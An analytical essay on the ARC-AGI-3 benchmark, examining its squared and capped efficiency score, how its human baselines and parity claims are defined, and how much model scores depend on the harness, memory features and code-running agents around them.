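The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs from the one above, almost certainly by mistake. It caps the ratio h_l / a_l at 1.15 and then squares the result, so a level can earn up to 1.3225. The documentation squares first and caps the level score at 1.15. But the paper's own text gives 115% as the maximum score for a level, and ARC Prize's release notes for the scoring software also describe an increase in the cap "from 100% to 115%".

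The order matters when a player is slow on a late level and fast elsewhere. If the player in the example takes twice the baseline on level 5 and easily beats it on the others, the documentation's rule gives 85%, while the printed equation gives 96.5%. At a score of 99.9%, the two rules can differ by at most 0.1 points.

Researchers have used both versions. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, scored the AI agent Sarbloh with the documentation's rule. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, used the printed rule, without the level weights or the ceiling for each game. Liew reports a score of 0.2645 for an agent that solved one game out of five, which is 1.3225 divided by five. Under the official rules, an agent that scores nothing on four games out of five can't get more than 0.20. Scores that ARC Prize hasn't calculated itself may therefore come from different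 formulas and not be directly comparable.

### The change of April 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, it used a stricter baseline, the move count of the second-best first-time player on each level, and capped each level's score at 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*.

ARC Prize gave a reason for each change. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without being able to know which option led to the shortest route. Someone who guessed right could set a baseline that good reasoning could not reliably match. The median depends less on a single lucky run. The old cap of 100% also meant that one weak level lowered the score of an otherwise excellent game. Under that cap, the player in the last row of the table would have scored 95%, because beating the baseline on four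 levels earned nothing extra. Both reasons are good, but the second change also lets a player who was slow on one level get a perfect score.

According to ARC Prize, the changes raised scores for both humans and AI by about 0.5 percentage points. The effect on a strong model could be much larger, because a looser baseline multiplies level scores. If the second-best player needed 8 moves and the median player 10, the change multiplies the score of anyone slower than both by (10/8)², or about 1.56. A score of 0.3% would rise to less than 0.5%, but a score of 60% would rise to almost 94%. Every frontier model scored below 1% at the time, so even a large loosening would have raised their scores only slightly. People score far higher, so it is harder to explain why their scores rose by only half a point, and ARC Prize doesn't break the figure down.

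The published scores don't help much either. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% in The Decoder's report on the launch to 0.50% in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, but OpenAI's GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient scoring rule cannot lower the score for the same moves, so something else must have changed too. ARC Prize may have run the model again.

The new baseline is the same as the old one on levels that only two or three people complete, because the upper median is then the second-best player. This applies to the final level in five of the 25 public games, and final levels carry the most weight.

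Astra would probably also reach human parity under the older, stricter baseline, which used the second-best player instead of the median. In the run that ARC Prize compared with people, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median player. The second-best players would have to use about half as many actions as the median players to match that. ARC Prize hasn't published a comparison with the old baseline, so this is an inference from an average, and Astra may well have used more actions than the second-best player on some levels.

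### Does squaring exaggerate the gap?

Critics objected from the start that squaring makes models look worse than they are. A model that needs one and a half times as many moves as the baseline scores 44%, which a reader could easily take to mean it is less than half as good as a person. ARC Prize replies that without the square, a model taking twice as many moves would still get 50%, which it considers too generous. It wants the score to separate nearly human play from much worse play.

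An exponent of 2 is a reasonable choice, but nothing about intelligence requires it. Liew suggests on theoretical grounds that the square reflects a trade-off between acting quickly and gathering information. This argument assumes a particular shape for the trade-off, which Liew proves only for a special class of games. It also implies that small departures from the ideal should barely lower the score, whereas under RHAE a player at the baseline who takes 1% more actions loses about 2% of the level's credit.

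The objection is weaker as an explanation of the very low scores of March 2026. A model can use at most five times the baseline number of moves on a level. Completing a level at that limit earns 4% with the square and 20% without it, so removing the square can multiply a score by at most five. Opus 4.6 would have gone from 0.50% to at most 2.5%. The models would have done badly under either rule because they failed to complete levels.

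Squaring makes no difference at parity, since 1 squared is still 1. It matters most for intermediate scores, which are also hard to interpret because very different performances can get the same score. In the five-level example, a player who completes only the first level, at baseline pace, gets 6.7%. So does a player who completes all five levels but takes almost four times as many moves as the baseline on each.

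The 2025 preview competition produced a similar result. One entry completed five levels with about 12,000 actions and scored 8.04%. Another completed 13 levels with about 109,000 actions and scored 6.71%, but ARC Prize gave second place to the entry with 13 levels. After the competition, it promised to distinguish more clearly between games completed, levels completed and the score. Anyone reading a score below 100% should first ask how many levels were completed.

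For capable models, unfinished levels probably account for most of the missing points. In one run on the public games, Banwait's agent lost 40.6 points out of 100. Banwait attributes 29.3 of them to levels the agent never completed and 11.3 to wasted moves on levels it did complete. This is one researcher's analysis of a single run, but it fits ARC Prize's observation that models tend to either understand a game and play it efficiently or not understand it at all. ARC Prize says that before the launch it had expected models to learn to finish the games but still need many more moves than people, so that efficiency would continue to separate models from people.

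### What the cap hides

The cap on level scores draws the opposite complaint, that it hides when an agent plays far better than a human. A player reaches the maximum of 1.15 by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, and using half as many earns nothing more. In Banwait's run, the agent earned the maximum on 62% of the levels it completed.

ARC Prize uses the cap because a model may stumble on a loophole. In its example, an AI finishes a level in two actions when the baseline is 20. The ratio is 10, and its square is 100. If that happened on level 2 of the five-level game and the model matched the baseline elsewhere, the game score without any cap would be 1,420%, so one programming error could decide the result of the whole test.

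Some cap is clearly necessary, and it doesn't affect whether a model has reached parity, but it makes the score useless for ranking models past that point. For example, Astra scored 99.9% in a run at the "high" setting for reasoning effort, and 98.6% in a run at the "max" setting, where it used 51.7% fewer actions than people. ARC Prize had to publish the action counts separately to show how far the model was ahead of the baseline. That is an adequate remedy as long as it does so for every model near the top.

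### Unlimited thinking and the human baseline

Banwait points out that the formula strongly favours heavy computation over trial and error, because computation doesn't lower a model's score, and built the agent Sarbloh accordingly. After each move, a conventional program lists the objects on the screen and works out which places the player can reach. The agent can then write code to test a plan before carrying it out in the game.

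People can also use fewer moves by thinking longer, but they had little reason to in this study. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each game, no scratch pad, and $5 for each game they finished. Someone who studied the screen for ten minutes before every important move would have used fewer moves but earned less money. The median successful attempt at a whole game took 8.1 minutes. The baseline therefore comes from people playing quickly, and it is compared with models whose thinking time doesn't affect the score.

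This means that people could probably do better than the baseline if they tried to save moves, though how much better is unknown. ARC Prize could find out by giving a new group of first-time players as long as they liked and paying them for every move they saved. The comparison isn't wrong, though, because ARC Prize states openly what it counts, and time alone doesn't help a player who never works out the rules.

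## Which people is the model being compared with?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it contrasted people, who can solve 100% of the games, with frontier models, which scored below 1%. The models' figure is an RHAE score, which falls with every unfinished level and can fall with every wasted move. The human figure means only that at least two people finished each game. If ARC Prize had scored its human players the way it scores models, their average would have been far below 100%.

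In these comparisons, "human" can mean at least four things: what some member of a panel can do, the median of the people who succeeded, the average tester, or an expert. A model can reach one of these standards long before another. ARC Prize uses the first when it says that people can solve every game and the second in its human baseline. Someone who reads in a headline that AI has matched humans is more likely to think of the average tester or an expert.

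### What a panel can do

The 100% combines the results of hundreds of people, each of whom tried only a few games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts, or about six per participant.

A panel does much better than its average member. Suppose ten people try each game and each has an independent 50% chance of finishing it. The chance that nobody finishes is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10 in 1,024. In about 98.9% of the games, at least two people will finish, although the average member finishes only half. A model would benefit in the same way if ARC Prize ran it ten times and credited it with every game it finished at least twice.

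The rule can also admit games that most people can't finish. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* made this point about the similar rule ARC Prize used for the previous test.

The panel result still shows that untrained people can finish every game, so when a model fails, the reason isn't that the game is impossible. Two finishers are enough to establish that, but they are weak evidence of how well a typical person plays.

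### The average tester

ARC Prize published how many people played each of the 25 public games and how many finished it. The figures, in the order of its table, add up as follows.

| Games | Attempts | Finished games |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 | 10+14+11+12+11+10+14+10+11+54+13+11+10 = 191 | 5+2+8+6+4+4+3+3+4+15+6+7+10 = 77 |
| Last 12 | 11+11+12+15+14+12+13+14+12+13+10+14 = 151 | 5+4+5+10+7+2+3+6+6+9+6+5 = 68 |
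| All 25 | 342 | 145 |

People finished the game they were playing in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42.4%. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the attempts, and only 15 of those succeeded. Without it, the rate is 130 out of 288, or 45.1%. In 15 of the 25 games, most of the people who tried did not finish. Everyone who played r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 people who played bp35 did.

Finishing a whole game is a demanding criterion, because someone who gives up on the last level, as four players of bp35 did, counts as a failure. Across the public games, *ARC-AGI-3* reports 1,614 completed levels, about 63% of the 2,543 there would have been if every player had finished every game they tried.

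RHAE gives people credit for such partial results, but it also lowers their scores for slow play. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester scored an estimated 48% on RHAE. OpenAI says it based the estimate on the official gameplay logs, but it doesn't explain how it treated restarted levels or the many players of lp85. It also had an interest in a low human figure, since it was comparing people with one of its own models. Even so, 48% is plausible given ARC Prize's counts, because it is a little above the share of games that people finished and well below the share of levels they completed.

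A forum user called momom2 arrived at a much vaguer estimate of 40% to 80% by reading ARC Prize's graphs with the help of an AI model. That is weak evidence, but momom2 is right that the launch comparison between 100% and less than 1% leaves out how the average person did. Momom2 also called the comparison "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That goes too far, because ARC Prize published its rule and the data from which anyone can work out a lower human figure.

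In March the omission made little difference to the conclusion, since a model scoring below 1% was far behind people by any definition of human level. It matters more for mid-range scores. A model that scored 60% on the public games would appear well short of human level, although it would have beaten the average tester.

The human average also depends on the test conditions. Players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many people evidently gave up early. Their bonus depended on the number of games they finished, so it made financial sense to abandon a hard game and try an easier one. With more time or a better reason to persist, they would probably have finished more games.

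### The players who reach the later levels

The human baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so how demanding it is depends on how many people completed that level. The next table shows this for the last level of each of five public games.

| Game | People who played | People who completed the last level | Whose move count is the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | The sixth-best player's |
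| tu93 | 13 | 9 | The fifth-best player's |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | The fourth-best player's |
| g50t | 14 | 3 | The second-best player's |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | The second-best player's |

A model that exactly matches the human baseline on the last level of r11l does as well as the sixth-best of ten people, slightly below the middle of the group. On the last level of bp35, matching the baseline means doing as well as the second-best of 14.

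The standard therefore tends to get stricter on later levels as players drop out, and those levels also carry the most weight in the score. Someone who never understood the rules of bp35 would have needed many moves to complete its last level, if they had managed it at all. Because they dropped out, the baseline doesn't reflect how many moves they would have needed. A model's failures do count, because it scores zero on any level it doesn't complete.

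The effect varies in strength, because a baseline set by two or three people can be too strict or too lenient by chance. momom2 similarly complains that some baselines are close to the best possible play and others are not. But on the whole, a model that reaches parity by this measure has matched people who were better than average at the game, and testers who gave up after five minutes can't have made parity easier.

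### Reading Astra's result

ARC Prize reports that the model Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. At that average, Astra would finish a level with a baseline of 40 actions in about 19. It ran at its maximum reasoning effort with the Provider Adapter, a harness that lets a model use its own provider's memory features.

These are large margins. The baseline is set so that about half of the people who complete a level do at least as well, so a typical successful player would beat it on roughly half of all levels. Astra beat it on nearly all of them, and on a typical level it needed fewer moves than most of the first-time players who completed it.

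According to ARC Prize's summary, Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. The result is stronger than this wording suggests, because the baseline is the median of only the people who completed the level. In 15 of the 25 public games, the median tester never completed the last level.

Astra was compared with a median rather than with any one person, so some people may have done better than it did. ARC Prize doesn't say whether the levels compared come from the public games, the semi-private games or both. Its graph shows only levels that Astra completed, and it isn't clear whether the 96.0% also leaves out unfinished levels. There can't have been many of those, since the run scored 98.6%.

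OpenAI's 48% for the average tester can't be compared directly with Astra's scores, because the 48% comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from the harder semi-private ones. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness (ARC Prize's minimal interface) and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, both above the average tester's 48%.

Harder games probably lower the average human score, because fewer people finish them. They don't automatically lower a person's score, since each level has its own baseline and a harder level usually has a higher one. If the average does fall, the average tester would score less than 48% on the semi-private games, and even Astra's lower score would be above the human average. This is likely but unproven, because ARC Prize released individual players' records only for the public games. It could settle the question by publishing the testers' average RHAE on the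 semi-private set, without revealing anything about the games.

### Human scores on the earlier tests

The same ambiguity affected ARC-AGI-1. In the first check of its private puzzles, two people scored 97% and 98% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). The paper lists the lack of reliable data on human performance as a weakness of ARC-AGI-1.

A much larger study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), gave lower figures. It recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave most of them five of the 800 public puzzles each. With three attempts per puzzle, people solved an average of 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. With two attempts, the evaluation figure fell to 60.2%. Only about ten people tried each puzzle, yet 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

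Participants' scores also varied widely around the average. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and about a sixth solved none. Many others left before the end, so LeGris and colleagues calculated what the average would be if the missing answers were all wrong and if they were all right. This gives a range of 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation puzzles.

They distinguish performance, or how well people do under particular conditions, from competence, or whether people can solve the puzzles at all. Performance varies with pay, time pressure and who takes part. Their own participants received $10 and a chance of a $1 bonus, so the 64.2% measures how well such workers do for that pay. The 98.8% is better evidence of competence, and more people or more attempts would probably have raised it. Likewise, ARC-AGI-3's 100% is evidence of competence, while its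 42% and 48% measure performance.

These distinctions mattered in late 2024, when a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues say it passed the "nominal human baseline". The score was well above the online workers' average but below the scores of both original testers, so whether the model outperformed people depended on which group it was compared with. Neither comparison was exact, because the workers, the testers and the model had attempted different sets of puzzles.

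ARC Prize's leaderboard listed human performance on ARC-AGI-2 as 100%. This was again a panel result, because at least two people had solved each puzzle. The average was much lower. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives it as 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites the same number from ARC Prize's website but says it is unclear which puzzles it covers. The ARC-AGI-2 paper reports that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted across all the final puzzles.

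The semi-private puzzles, on which ARC Prize scores models, seem to be harder than that. The second forum post estimates from a chart in the paper that an average of 4.8 people solved each one. If at least nine people tried each puzzle, as ARC Prize's announcement suggests, the average person solved 53% or fewer. By this rough estimate, the 52.9% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was close to the average person's result, although it looked like about half of human performance on the leaderboard.

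The post also points out a misleading contrast between the two tests. The leaderboard gave the "human panel" 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which makes the newer puzzles look slightly easier for people, but the 98% was one person's score. The 100% also needs a qualification, because a puzzle could pass the check if two people each solved just one of its test grids. This makes no difference for most puzzles, which have a single test grid, but about a third of those that ARC Prize tried out had more.

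### Experts and "superhuman" scores

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, one of the best players in the world, and everyone could understand what a win meant. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts such matches with research on natural language understanding (NLU), where "human" usually meant a group of hired annotators or online workers. Several language benchmarks nevertheless led to claims of superhuman performance.

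SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks, and the best systems beat the human baseline on six of them. Declerck and colleagues found that the comparison was unfair in several ways. Systems answered every test question, but on most tasks people answered only a sample, in one case 3% of the total. Some human scores were averages, and others came from a majority vote among several people. On one reading task, workers earned about $3.60 an hour, and the systems may lead there partly because people had little reason to be careful. Some of the official answers were also wrong or ambiguous. A system can still match those answers by learning patterns in the training data, while a person who reads the question properly is marked wrong.

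Some of these flaws made the human baseline harder for the machines to beat. A majority vote usually raises the human score by removing individual slips, while low pay probably lowers it. Because the baseline reflected a mixture of such choices, it was unclear what beating it meant.

ARC Prize's study of ARC-AGI-3 avoids many of these problems. People played every game in the test, under supervision and with the same prompt as the models. Their fixed fee alone came to at least $77 an hour. However, the study did not include a group of experts.

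Someone who has mastered a game is no longer learning it, so the experts in a test of learning would have to be people who are exceptionally good at games they have never seen. Choosing them by background may not work. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's results on ARC-AGI-2 and their occupation, programming skill or self-reported talent for puzzles, although the results varied widely. ARC Prize could instead select the people who do best on some of the games and then measure them on others. Parity with that group would come closer to meeting ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires learning as efficiently as a human "can".

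For a claim about work, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, the natural comparison is with people who do the job for a living, rather than with these experts or the average tester.

### What a parity claim must state

Other fields of AI testing have begun to set standards for reporting human comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It also asks for their performance statistics, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If the human figure is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's, the report should briefly justify the choice.

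ARC Prize isn't subject to this standard but meets much of it. It has described its participants, their pay and their time limits, and explained why it uses a median. The main gap is that it gives no average human score for the semi-private games on which it ranks the models.

Anyone claiming human parity should therefore describe the players and the harness, and state how the testers treated people who failed, which statistic represents those who succeeded, and whether people and model faced the same tasks. For Astra, the claim would be roughly that on 96.0% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, the model, at maximum reasoning effort and with its provider's memory features, used fewer actions than the median first-time player who completed the level. The players were paid members of the public tested in San Francisco. ARC Prize would still have to specify which set of games the levels came from.

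## How much of the score comes from the software around the model?

Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 37 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. The two harnesses differ in how much information the model can retain from one move to the next. Neither contains hints about the games or lets the model run programs.

### What the model remembers between moves

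A language model retains nothing between requests, so for each move it has only its training and the text the harness sends. Each ARC-AGI-3 picture has 4,096 cells and a game can last hundreds of turns, so sending the whole history soon becomes impractical, and the harness's designers must decide what to leave out.

Reasoning models do most of their thinking in private, and the Standard harness keeps only their short visible reply. According to the prompt, the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes, but it loses any plan it doesn't write down by the next move. OpenAI examined the official harness in July 2026 and found that it also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit allows at most 42 pictures.

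The effect is a little like a game in which a different person makes each move. Each new player sees the recent pictures and reads the notes earlier players left, but can't ask them what they were thinking. Clever players who wrote good notes could still win, but they would spend much of their time working out what the previous player was trying to do.

The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning. When the conversation gets too long, it uses compaction, in which the provider's software replaces older material with a summary. The model may lose details that the summary omits, but it doesn't have to work out its plan again before each move.

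### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI had examined the harness because GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. It ran Sol on the 25 public games, first with the official harness and then with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens, the word fragments in which models write. In the second run, Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

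According to OpenAI, Sol spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. The drop in tokens also suggests that the higher score didn't come from more thinking, which would have produced more text.

The experiment leaves some questions open because OpenAI ran it on its own model, gave one combined result for the two settings, and didn't report repeated runs. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for a better score, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that figure with Sol's 38.3%, but the two scores come from different games and different harnesses. Opus 5's score is official, and ARC Prize calculates official scores on the semi-private games. Sol's official score on those games was lower than its score on the public ones, so the experiment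 didn't show that Sol plays better than Opus 5.

### Astra's scores with both harnesses

ARC Prize provided stronger evidence in September, when it ran Astra itself on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
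|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than its best result with the Standard harness. Its score with the Standard harness depended heavily on effort, presumably because the model had to redo much of its reasoning at each move.

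The last row is hard to explain by retained reasoning alone. A model that does no hidden reasoning has none to retain, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. Much of that gain may have come from the adapter's handling of long histories. ARC Prize hasn't reported testing the two features separately, and the "none" setting may not switch off hidden reasoning completely.

Oddly, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort on the Standard harness. A model that can't reason in private may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The difference could also be chance. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that each result comes from a single run, so small differences, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, may mean nothing. The gap between the harnesses is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

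The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort with both harnesses, across the public and semi-private games. On these, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. With the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six, probably because at lower effort the model makes more moves and has to reread the history before each one.

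### Why 99.9% and 7.8% don't belong together

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done so too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Assuming ARC Prize didn't change that harness between the two tests, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol under the same conditions.

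That is still a very large improvement. But of the 92 points between the headline figures, 37 separate two runs of the same model, Astra. A fair comparison with the 99.9% score would require Sol's score on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. The closest published figure is OpenAI's 38.3%, which was measured on the public games with OpenAI's own software.

### Purpose-built harnesses and unfamiliar games

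Retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing specific to ARC-AGI-3, but a harness designed for the test can contain a great deal that is specific to it. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that replays moves recorded from human players. It scores 100% on every public game, which shows only that people had already solved those games.

Before the launch, ARC Prize tested whether less blatant help carries over to new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model search its history by writing Python code. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On the game bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without it.

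The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the pictures and operate the controls, so an inability to do either can't explain its 0.0% without the harness. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so Duke's harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. This shows that success on a few games is a poor guide to the rest, but it doesn't support ARC Prize's broader conclusion that engineered harnesses do not carry over from the games their designers have seen to new ones.

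### Agents that write programs about the game

Later in 2026, several teams built agents that scored at or near 100% on the public games. These agents run inside coding software such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, where a model can keep files and run programs.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops the Duke team's approach further. The harness logs every picture, action and result, and the model searches the log with code when it needs something. A log can exceed 300,000 lines, but the model reads only a small part at a time. The prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't tell the model to simulate the game. With a limit of 500 actions per game, adding the log to an ordinary coding agent raised the score by an average of 18.0 points across three models. Given 2,000 actions per game, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 94.6% in one pass, and 97.4%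 after the team reran some games and kept the better results.

Fox and colleagues also varied the tools to find out what produced the gain. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% when it could also search for text patterns, and 38.3% when it could run Python as well. Adding tools for writing and editing files raised the score to 41.2%. With all the tools but no log, it scored 24.0%. The model therefore needed both a perfect record and the ability to analyse it with code to reach its highest scores.

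*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that gives the model more structure. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness replays the whole history through this program and reports every wrong prediction. Once the program's predictions match the history, the model can use it to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, without using any real moves. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction. In the game ls20, for example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but it turned blue, so the model had to add a rule about colour.

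Each part of this design contributes to the score. On the ten games with the longest human baselines, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full system, 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of a program, 59.2% without the planning tools, and 52.4% without the check during play. In one run without the check, the model wrongly treated refuelling stations as reusable and continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, until it ran out of energy.

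*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lets the model decide whether a simulation is worth building. The model playing the game can ask a second agent to build or repair a program that sets up the starting state, applies actions, draws the resulting picture and recognizes a win or a loss. Opus 4.8 scored 88.49% when the playing model decided when to ask for help, but 83.07% when the harness ordered repairs automatically after each failed check. The automatic repairs produced programs that matched the observed moves more accurately, but a program can predict every movement on the screen and still be wrong about the goal.

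With Tycho, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 each completed all 183 public levels and scored 100.00%. Opus 5 used 61% fewer actions than the human baseline total.

Several teams tested Sol at maximum effort on the same 25 public games, so its results show how much the score can vary with the same model.

| What surrounds GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% | OpenAI |
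| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex, with files and code | 62.3% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Schema | 96.7% | Zeng and colleagues |
| Tycho | 100.00% | Lehmann and colleagues |

The teams didn't coordinate their action limits or number of attempts, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Even so, the scores vary so widely that a public-set score means little unless the harness is named beside it.

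### Whose ability is it?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that frontier models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know. One could equally conclude that the harness supplies part of the ability. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test planning, among other things, and a search procedure in the harness does some of the planning for the model.

How much credit a model deserves for a score depends partly on who thought of the procedure. In the game m0r0, a player steers two blocks through a maze at once. Models using PRO-LONG wrote their own simulation and search without being asked, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. Inventing a suitable tool is good evidence of problem-solving, and the model deserves the credit for it. If the designers build the search and tell the model when to use it,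 they share the credit.

Strong models seem to need less of this guidance. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* compares a coding agent that only has to describe the game's rules in text with versions that must also maintain a simulation, simplify it, and check it against the history. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using a better model or more reasoning effort often raised the score more than switching between versions of the agent. At maximum effort, Sol completed every public level with the text version and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. All versions could run code and keep files, so the result doesn't show that Sol could do this without those tools.

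All these scores come from games that the designers could inspect. Lehmann and colleagues developed Tycho on five of the 25 games it later played, including both tr87 and bp35, and people revised its design based on earlier runs. Hidden games would be a better test, and the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition uses them. The Duck, a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, won the competition's first milestone prize (ARC Prize, 2026). Its method therefore has some value beyond the public set, although winning doesn't show how close it came to human play.

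It isn't clear whether the public games are easier or harder than the others. In April, ARC Prize described them as materially easier than the private games. In its current testing policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private games and predicts higher scores on the semi-private set. Sol's official results, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April description. If the current description is correct, the average human tester might score more than 48% on the semi-private games, and Astra's 62.7% might not be above the human average.

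### The dispute over memory

OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that ChatGPT and Codex also preserve that reasoning. If so, a harness that discards it tests the model in a condition its users rarely encounter. The comparison with people strengthens the case. ARC Prize's testing policy promises to replicate "the exact same testing procedure" for people and machines as far as it can. Its human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their plans from one key press to the next, while a model whose reasoning is discarded loses any plan it hasn't written down.

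ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It expects a future AGI to manage under those conditions. It also wants to compare companies' models on equal terms, which is easier if they all use the same minimal interface.

But the same interface can disadvantage some models more than others. When the harness discards hidden reasoning, a model trained to rely on it loses more than a model that usually explains its reasoning in its replies. The Decoder also reported a complaint that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had.

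In his answer to OpenAI, Chollet rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies that use different settings.

By this standard, retained reasoning and compaction are general features. OpenAI uses them in its own products, and they would help with any long task. TNW objects that "an assembled system" earned the 99.9% score, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection is weak because TNW also acknowledges that any developer can switch these features on, so customers can buy much the same system.

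PRO-LONG's log also appears to be a general aid. Fox and colleagues tried it on NetHack, a computer game about exploring a dungeon, in which death ends the game. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got equally far would win. GPT-5.6 played sets of five games in a row, and its best score per set averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Schema's tools helped with other tests too. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, which hides its rules in short strings of text, Astra at medium effort won 19 games with Schema and 11 without.

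These results suggest that such harnesses contain more than tricks for ARC-AGI-3. However, all of the tests are games with fixed actions and clear feedback, and in ARC-AGI-3 a short program can capture the rules exactly. It is not yet known how well the same methods work where outcomes are uncertain and there is no signal that a level is complete. ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, and cautioned that the results reflect the model and its tools together, since the human players could not run code.

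The Provider Adapter is the fairer condition for testing a claim of human parity, because it gives the model something closer to an ordinary player's memory without supplying a ready-made method for the games. The Standard harness instead tests whether a model can learn a game through notes alone, which is in some ways harder. Astra's score of 62.7% shows that it can do so only in part. We don't know whether people could do better, because nobody has tested them under those conditions.

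### From one official condition to two

In April 2026, ARC Prize barred harnesses from its official scores. It planned to give all models the same prompt and no tools, arguing that future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding". Scores from tailored harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report their own results and ARC Prize normally does not verify them.

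Since September, ARC Prize has published official results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes. This is only a partial reversal, because most of the April objections were to harnesses built for the test, which remain barred. *ARC-AGI-3* also predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harness research into their own interfaces, as they had already done with step-by-step reasoning. Companies now offer retained reasoning and compaction this way too.

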